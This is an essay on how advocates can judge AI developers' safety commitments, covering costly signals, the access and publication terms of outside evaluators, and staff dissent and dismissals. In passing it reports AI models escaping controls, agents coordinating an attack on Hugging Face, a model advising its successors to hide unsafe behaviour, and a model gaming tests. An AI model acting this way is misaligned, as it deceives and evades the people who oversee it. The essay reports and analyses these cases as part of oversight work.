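Some actions are better evidence of a developer's commitment to safety than others. A costly signal is an action that would demand too great a sacrifice from a developer without a real commitment to safety. As with passing an inspection, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a committed developer is to do it than an uncommitted one. The numbers below are only illustrative.

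Suppose an advocate thinks it equally likely that a developer is committed or uncommitted. The developer publishes a thoughtful essay about risk, which 90% of committed developers and 80% of uncommitted ones would publish. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is committed becomes

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

Now suppose that it instead does something that 40% of committed developers and only 5% of uncommitted ones would do. The chance becomes

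0.5 × 0.4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 89%.

The essay multiplies the odds by 1.125 and the act multiplies them by 8. Matching the act would take about 18 such essays if each were independent evidence, and more in practice because essays from one company are not independent. Failing to act is much weaker evidence than acting, because most committed developers in this example do not act either, and it lowers the estimate only to about 39%. Failing to publish the essay would lower it to 33%, which helps to explain why nearly every developer publishes one.

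The steps taken in 2026 involved a greater sacrifice than writing an essay, but how much greater is hard to say. OpenAI paused after one of its models had escaped its controls, when any company worried about lawsuits might have done the same. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra gave up sales, but businesses may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit could also have held it back.

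Anthropic's delay was less obviously forced. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying no incident had prompted it. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) quotes him as saying the company's precautions had led to "costly delays". HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

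Anthropic's shares rose 8% on news of the delay, according to Financial Times figures in HuffPost Greece. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. A company with no real commitment might therefore have expected a delay to win back some of that support and please investors. But Amodei could not have been sure of that reaction, and the share price reflects investors' overall expectations, which may include relief about lawsuits as well as the effect of lost time. If half of committed developers and a quarter of uncommitted ones would have done the same, the delay should raise the estimated probability that Anthropic is committed from 50% to 67%, a real gain in trust but well short of proof.

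In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, on the grounds that pausing alone would help nobody, and nine months later it held back a model alone. Neither the pledge nor its withdrawal was a good guide to what the company would do. Mowshowitz had drawn a similar lesson in the spring from Anthropic's confrontation with the US Department of War, for which he gave it credit. He had more hope that a developer would take a particular stand now than that it would keep a promise to take one later. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes has, but writes that at other times it has not, or has had little choice.

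### Raising and lowering trust by rule

The LessWrong essay of September 2026 against leniency towards developers lists actions that would earn them gentler treatment. It ranks these from the strongest evidence of good faith to the weakest, and estimates how likely at least one leading developer was to take each within a year.

| Action | Author's probability |
|---|---|
| Consistently support an American bill to pause AI development within three years, if other countries agree to pause too | 1% |
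| Spend over 1% of training compute on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, and keep a sixfold safety margin below danger thresholds | 5% |
| Give up any right to approve what outside evaluators publish | 10% |
| Increase funding for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, more than a hundredfold | 30% |
| Publish an account of an incident before outsiders discover it | 20% |
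| Back a binding law against its commercial interests that it used to oppose | 40% |
| Support the AI Kill Switch Act, a limited bill before Congress | 60% |

Anthropic once promised something close to the second item. According to its changelog, in October 2024 it replaced a requirement to use 1% of compute for this purpose, and a sixfold buffer, with more general language. The company said that specific methods go out of date and that the science was too immature to set the right margin. The author therefore gave a 5% chance in 2026 to an action that had been Anthropic's written policy three years earlier.

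The author's probabilities measure how likely a company is to take an action, not how much the action would show about whether the company can be trusted. Paying for an industry body would show little, since a rich company could do it mainly to improve its image or influence the body's standards. Giving up control over what evaluators publish would show more, because a company with something to hide would have the most to lose from it.

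A list like this is most useful if advocates agree on it before the events. Otherwise sceptics can dismiss every good act as publicity, and the company's supporters can excuse every lapse. Samin urged Anthropic's employees to write down what evidence would make them leave, and the Anthropic researcher who disputed his claims already had written conditions for resigning. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. He didn't specify how long the pause had to be, so people can now argue about whether the delay to January counts.

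A workable rule would raise trust when a developer makes a voluntary sacrifice, but hardly at all for essays and statements of intent. It would lower trust whenever a developer withdraws a promise, but by less if the developer does so openly, before the promise starts to bind, than if it deletes the promise quietly. Under this rule, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in 2026, which it announced and explained, should damage its reputation less than the unannounced removal of its plan to afford a pause, although the pledge was far more important and got far more attention.

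The harder a promise was to keep, the more keeping it should count towards trust. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company's automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards met its goal almost three months early. This is useful work, and Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding. But the company chose the goal and judged the result, and meeting the goal did not conflict with commercial pressure, so this success is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if keeping a promise threatened its lead.

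Developers will be tempted to pick the least demanding items on any published rule, so advocates would have to revise the list as actions became easier or more fashionable. The rule would also need consequences. A reader of Samin's post pointed out that a financial auditing firm that loses its reputation for honesty can quickly go bankrupt, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. AI developers have few customers who would leave over a broken safety promise, so until that changes, any penalty has to come from the people who decide whether to work for a developer, fund it, praise it or regulate it.

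## Working with developers: access, independence and the right to publish

Researchers who want to check what OpenAI or Anthropic says about an unreleased model need the company's permission to examine it. The conditions the company attaches largely determine how much anyone else can learn from the researchers' findings.

### What evaluators get and what they give up

Developers can share a great deal when they want to. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR examine its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought, the notes it writes while working out an answer. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public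 version.

Evaluators sometimes also see a company's criticism of its own work. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

In return, evaluators mostly give up some freedom to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Developers and evaluators have also discussed letting the company's employees watch evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect trade secrets, but make evaluators more dependent on a single company and less able to compare it with its rivals.

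### The terms that decide independence

An honest evaluator can still give the public a misleading picture if the company chose the question. For example, a careful report on whether a model helps people make weapons gives no evidence about whether the model obeys its operators. OpenAI says the company and the evaluator should agree on scope and access before testing starts. But the two sides don't bargain as equals, because if the company refuses, the evaluator has nothing to study.

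The evaluator METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The companies do give it access and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR would lose these if a company ended the relationship, so refusing payment removes most of the financial conflict of interest but not all of it. OpenAI's 2025 rules, as summarised by Stan Ventures, allow it to give assessors money or computing power as long as the support does not depend on their results. An assessor who wants another contract may still prefer not to annoy OpenAI. OpenAI also says that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, which at least lets readers take them into account.

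Redactions are easier to accept when an independent reviewer has read the redacted text. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the redacted passages in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

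A company that can approve a whole report has far more power than one that can only redact it, because it can block a conclusion. Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it only redacted confidential information.

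Evaluators also need to talk to employees, who may know about undocumented problems. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. A public letter in September had set out other minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

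### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire were the first test of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its team will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
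4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are worth testing. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo can talk to OpenAI's employees much less freely than a colleague could. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo's team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore couldn't discuss a problem with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI knowing about the conversation, which could deter the people Apollo most needs to hear from.

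OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it. If they don't, and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a true and damaging account that nothing else proves.

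The other three agreements have different limits. Mowshowitz reports that Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks and that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. It had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, with the attack on Hugging Face as its example, but this first phase does not include that. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two sides agreeing what it will cover.

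Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI might want to buy is an awkward choice of outside assessor.

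In NPR's report on the programme, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and one of the safety researchers it dismissed in October. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones objected that each assessor got different terms and that OpenAI had the final say on much of what they would investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

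OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even so, Apollo's assessors may see training data that few OpenAI employees ever look at and still be unable to ask an employee they meet by chance what went wrong last month.

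Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. Apart from the broken promise on access, his main complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap, because testing one model can't show whether the company will keep its rules when it trains the next. The signed terms fall well short of what Altman promised, though OpenAI calls this only the first phase and could still do what he said.

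Altman's promise still had consequences. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed at the same time as Korbak, says he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already committed to much more, and nobody had a good answer. A public promise gives evaluators something to cite in a negotiation and sympathetic employees a reason to take their side.

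### What Anthropic did under its pledge

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not settled what Faculty could see or publish. On 15 October it announced much clearer terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe these terms, which differ from Apollo's at OpenAI on nearly every point.

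| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see them | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves the people Apollo may talk to |
| What the company keeps back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
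| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute narrow redactions | No removal of a finding merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has created three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face about making it an evaluator.

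Anthropic has therefore come much closer to keeping its pledge than OpenAI has to keeping Altman's, but only for one evaluator, which Anthropic chose itself. METR's team of six may also be too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice behind them. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the amount of reading that employee-level access brings. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement and hoped it would become standard.

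### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The METR and Redwood Research reports of August 2026 show what outsiders can learn from brief access after a serious incident. OpenAI at first planned to give the investigators two days. They eventually had six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If OpenAI had refused to give them more time, their findings would have been less accurate, and readers might never have known what was missing.

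The investigators found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been in contact, and that around 700 took part in the coordinated attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, has since cited these figures against the company.

The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the report said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote afterwards that these agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said researchers lacked good ways to understand what groups of AI agents are doing and aiming for. Unlimited access would not have solved that problem, though more time would have let people check more of the agents' work.

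OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. According to Reuters, the authors also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had cut nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They stood by all their findings and spoke well of the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted, with unusual frankness, that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls as they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

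That worry is reasonable, since a report that scared every developer away from outside investigations could leave the public knowing less about the next incident. But it is also a motive for conciliation, and readers can't tell which sentences it changed. The investigation is good evidence that cooperation can produce embarrassing facts, but weaker evidence that evaluators will reveal something a company has kept hidden, because OpenAI had already acknowledged in July that its models carried out the attack.

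### The charge that access buys silence

Rumman Chowdhury, who now runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". On this view, evaluators choose their words knowing that they need another invitation, so a company doesn't need to threaten them.

METR's record is the best evidence that this does not always happen. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, METR said publicly that it had been given relatively little time to test the model, and that the model tended to manipulate tests in its own favour (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*). In May 2026 METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff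 survey Anthropic relied on was too small and poorly framed to show much about the overall risk. In October METR announced the vulnerabilities that it and Redwood Research had found in three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring system.

Neither company stopped working with METR. Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator five months after the critical review, and OpenAI signed its new agreement less than a month after METR announced the vulnerabilities. An evaluator known to criticise is useful to a developer that wants to persuade governments it is being checked. That gives METR some bargaining power, but an evaluator without its reputation or donors would find it hard to get as much.

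METR's best-known finding came on 5 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale. After studying internal data and interviewing staff between 12 August and 29 October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

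The report was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the report's main estimate. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. People who expected to lose their access for displeasing Anthropic would probably not say this in public.

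But it is hard to say how unwelcome the main finding was to Anthropic. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Investors may also like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reasoning in the February risk report is better evidence of independence, because it offered the company no such benefit.

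Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. McCandlish accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said a full account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about. This is a good argument and would apply to almost any honest report on the subject, but it also means a company can let an evaluator announce an alarming conclusion while the public sees little of the evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how much further the acceleration could go.

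METR had negotiated the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, says that the full report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. That judgement is more credible because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration and changed its mind after seeing private data.

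Cases on the other side are harder to find, partly because outsiders can't see the findings an evaluator decides not to publish, or what researchers would have found if a company had invited them. METR's record therefore can't show how evaluators in general behave. The Hugging Face investigators' admission suggests that even the most independent evaluators feel some of the pressure Chowdhury describes. That pressure will be stronger on SecureBio, which needs Anthropic's permission to publish and hopes for better terms later, and on firms that also want developers as customers.

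Readers of an evaluator's report are best protected when the evaluator is free to say what it asked for and did not get. If the report lists refused interviews, missing logs and redacted evidence, readers can decide how far to discount its conclusions. Without such a list, the company may have refused nothing, or the contract may have barred the evaluator from reporting refusals.

Evaluators could demand more by refusing bad terms together, as their public letter implies. But METR signed an agreement with OpenAI for less than it had proposed a month earlier. This was probably the right choice, since a narrow look at OpenAI's largest training run is better than none and OpenAI disclosed the difference. However, it also showed that a developer can reject an evaluator's proposal and still name the evaluator as a participant in its programme. A legal right of entry, like a bank examiner's, would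 change this because the company could no longer withdraw access.

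## Influence from inside: taking jobs, dissenting and resigning

A developer needs its staff to train models, so it can't ignore them as easily as it can turn away an outside evaluator. Many advocates have therefore taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, hoping to do useful safety work and to influence what the company does. Other advocates think these employees mostly help to build the AI systems they are worried about.

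### The case for taking the job

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the fullest explanations of the choice to work for an AI developer. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, then joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them to try.

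Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway, partly because a frontier company can do some things better than outsiders can. It can study the most capable models, publish evidence of frightening behaviour, set an example to rivals and advise governments. He preferred the industry with Anthropic to the one he imagined without it, but noted that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing elsewhere.

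Carlsmith also thought that taking a job at Anthropic could be right even if the company did more harm than good. By default, employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful organisation usually does harm. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and he believed this was true of the safety work that people he knew, such as Evan Hubinger, did at Anthropic.

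Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, made a similar case in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks a competitive developer can invent cheap safety measures that others copy, test policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. He also thinks outside groups can achieve as much. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, so nobody could regard him as independent even if he worked elsewhere.

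People who take these jobs often add that someone less careful would otherwise fill them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the hope of influencing the company, because the harm they do and the influence they have both depend on how hard they are to replace. A researcher whom Anthropic could easily replace does little harm by taking the job, but her threat to leave also achieves little. If she is hard to replace, the threat is more effective, but her work also gives Anthropic more help in the race.

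### The case against

Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety. Carlsmith warned that this could lead them to think alike, make them hesitate to criticise the company, and keep them out of nonprofits and governments that need them more. He admitted that he was adding to the problem, but accepted this because he thought Anthropic was the best place for his particular work.

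A safety researcher also makes the employer look more respectable, which is why Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects when alignment researchers talk cheerfully about their work. He thinks their acceptance of the AI race helps to keep it going. Carlsmith tried to avoid making Anthropic look more respectable by stating exactly how little of its conduct he endorsed. One reader of his essay replied that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views, yet the company's lobbying did not appear to reflect them.

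Pay was the most contested subject. One commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, much of it in shares. Another argued that someone who helps to evaluate Claude should not stand to lose a fortune if the evaluation shows that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and greatest for the company's leaders. He still planned to accept the shares for now, because he could donate some of the money and he valued security, freedom and being able to help his family.

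An Anthropic employee in the discussion said he had never noticed his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company. He thought his friends, his status and his fear of hurting people's feelings biased him far more. A reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee's honest account makes the problem look worse, because shares are much easier to give up than the good opinion of colleagues. Another commenter sensibly concluded that staff should refuse the shares and also have a plan for resisting the views of the people around them.

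Carlsmith negotiated some protection for his public writing. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said he would treat any failure of this arrangement as a strong reason to leave.

The case for joining is weakest where a company would have to make a large sacrifice. Carlsmith was wary of plans that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple the company. Karnofsky, in remarks that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's essay, said he personally would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would influence governments and rivals or just make them laugh. Someone who joins a developer to be there at the decisive moment should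 expect this kind of argument, and good evidence of danger may not be enough to win it.

### Why staff have leverage

Developers compete for the few people who know how to build frontier models, and those people can easily find work elsewhere. When one leaves for reasons of conscience, the company loses skills it can't quickly replace, and colleagues and potential recruits may reconsider working there. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks companies fear that their staff will conclude they work for "the bad guys". He wants more employees to object loudly and, if necessary, to quit and say why.

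Staff do not always use this power for safety. In 2023, about 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman was reinstated. Employees also cannot object to something they don't know about. Wiblin complains that Anthropic promoted its draft federal law privately, which made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to oppose.

Employees can object more safely as a group, because a company would struggle to punish a large number of people it needs. In July 2026, employees of the major developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. It called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

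The heads of the leading companies did not back the idea until September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public. Amodei's essay that month had almost the same title as the letter and made a similar request, so he probably took some of his language from the letter and learned from it that many of the industry's own staff would welcome a slowdown. It is hard to credit the letter with more. Anthropic had already called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow development, as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) notes, and the attack gave every company a reason to reconsider.

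### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for about three years, nearly all of it at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had found the company's efforts sincere. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

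His complaint was about the race. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries a fuller text of his announcement, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how great the danger was. People at Anthropic did understand it, he wrote, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought that no private company should take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. He asked other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions, and suggested that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

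The post had more than 115 million views. Amodei published his call for a slower pace four days later and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The timing suggests the resignation had some effect, although Amodei may already have been working on the essay.

When an Anthropic safety researcher left earlier in the year to write poetry and warned that the world was in peril, nothing similar happened. The main difference was probably the attack on Hugging Face and METR's report on it, which appeared shortly before Coxon resigned. He told the Journal that the report had shocked him. His warning reached people who had just read about AI agents breaking into a company. They knew the details partly because OpenAI employees had helped outsiders investigate.

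Enthusiasts for rapid AI development suspected a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the largest companies. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and from people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. Organised publicity helps to explain how an unknown researcher became famous in a week, but it does not make his warning false. Coxon rejected the word "whistleblower" because he had revealed no secrets and had only repeated publicly what researchers say in private.

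For the same reason, laws that reward whistleblowers might not help people like him. On 5 October he testified to New York's city council, which was considering a bill to give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines (The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*).

Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, which made his sincerity harder to doubt, but he had kept his shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him on 9 November why he did not give up what he called "blood money", he answered "I like money, bro". Days later, after much ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The shares were easier for his opponents to discuss than his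 views on superintelligence, though they had no bearing on whether those views were right.

At the same event he said he was not sure he had been right to leave. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes him as saying he had "not been convinced" that he had achieved as much by leaving as he would have by staying and doing safety research. By 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he thought that there was no longer enough time for such research and that only political action would slow the companies down.

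Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. He wrote publicly that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees both men as caught in the same trap, since neither believes that one company can safely stop alone. Their decisions also make sense because Coxon's job was to make models more capable and Hubinger's is to make them safer. Hubinger's statement is a good example of open dissent by a senior employee, and there has been no report of Anthropic punishing him for it.

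### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had worked to keep AI systems' reasoning visible to the people who monitor them, and in 2025 they had co-written a paper on keeping models' chains of thought readable.

In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid new model designs that reason for longer without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In August, Balesni and colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

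On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with that researcher to delete messages automatically. Balesni says the investigators named the researcher as Greenblatt. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

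The two sides agree on little beyond these events.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they leak secrets? | All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, which it has not identified |
| Why did it dismiss Korbak? | It told him, without details, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | It has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation |
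| Why did it dismiss Wang? | It told her she had accessed an executive's email; she says she had asked to lose that access, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |
| Did Signal matter? | Deleting messages is normal security practice | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Was it about safety? | Korbak and Balesni believe so | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

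On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring, admit outside assessors as promised, and protect a culture in which staff could disagree. OpenAI answered the next day by alleging a further, unspecified "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct.

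Wiblin thought the explanations looked like pretexts because OpenAI dismissed the researchers at the same moment but gave each a different one. That is suspicious but not conclusive, since one investigation can uncover different offences by different people. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous about secrets, because weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and METR has since hired him. Even Balesni said part of him hoped he was the victim of a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

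OpenAI could settle much of this dispute without publishing secrets by showing its evidence to an independent person whom both sides accept. So far, both OpenAI and the researchers have asked the public to take their word.

The company had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on the superalignment team and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both disputes, people had good work-related reasons to consult outsiders, but rules protecting trade secrets restricted what they could share. Korbak now wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Anthropic's terms with METR are clearer, but they exclude model architecture, so an Anthropic employee with the same worry about opaque designs could not discuss the details with METR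 either.

### Speaking out and keeping quiet

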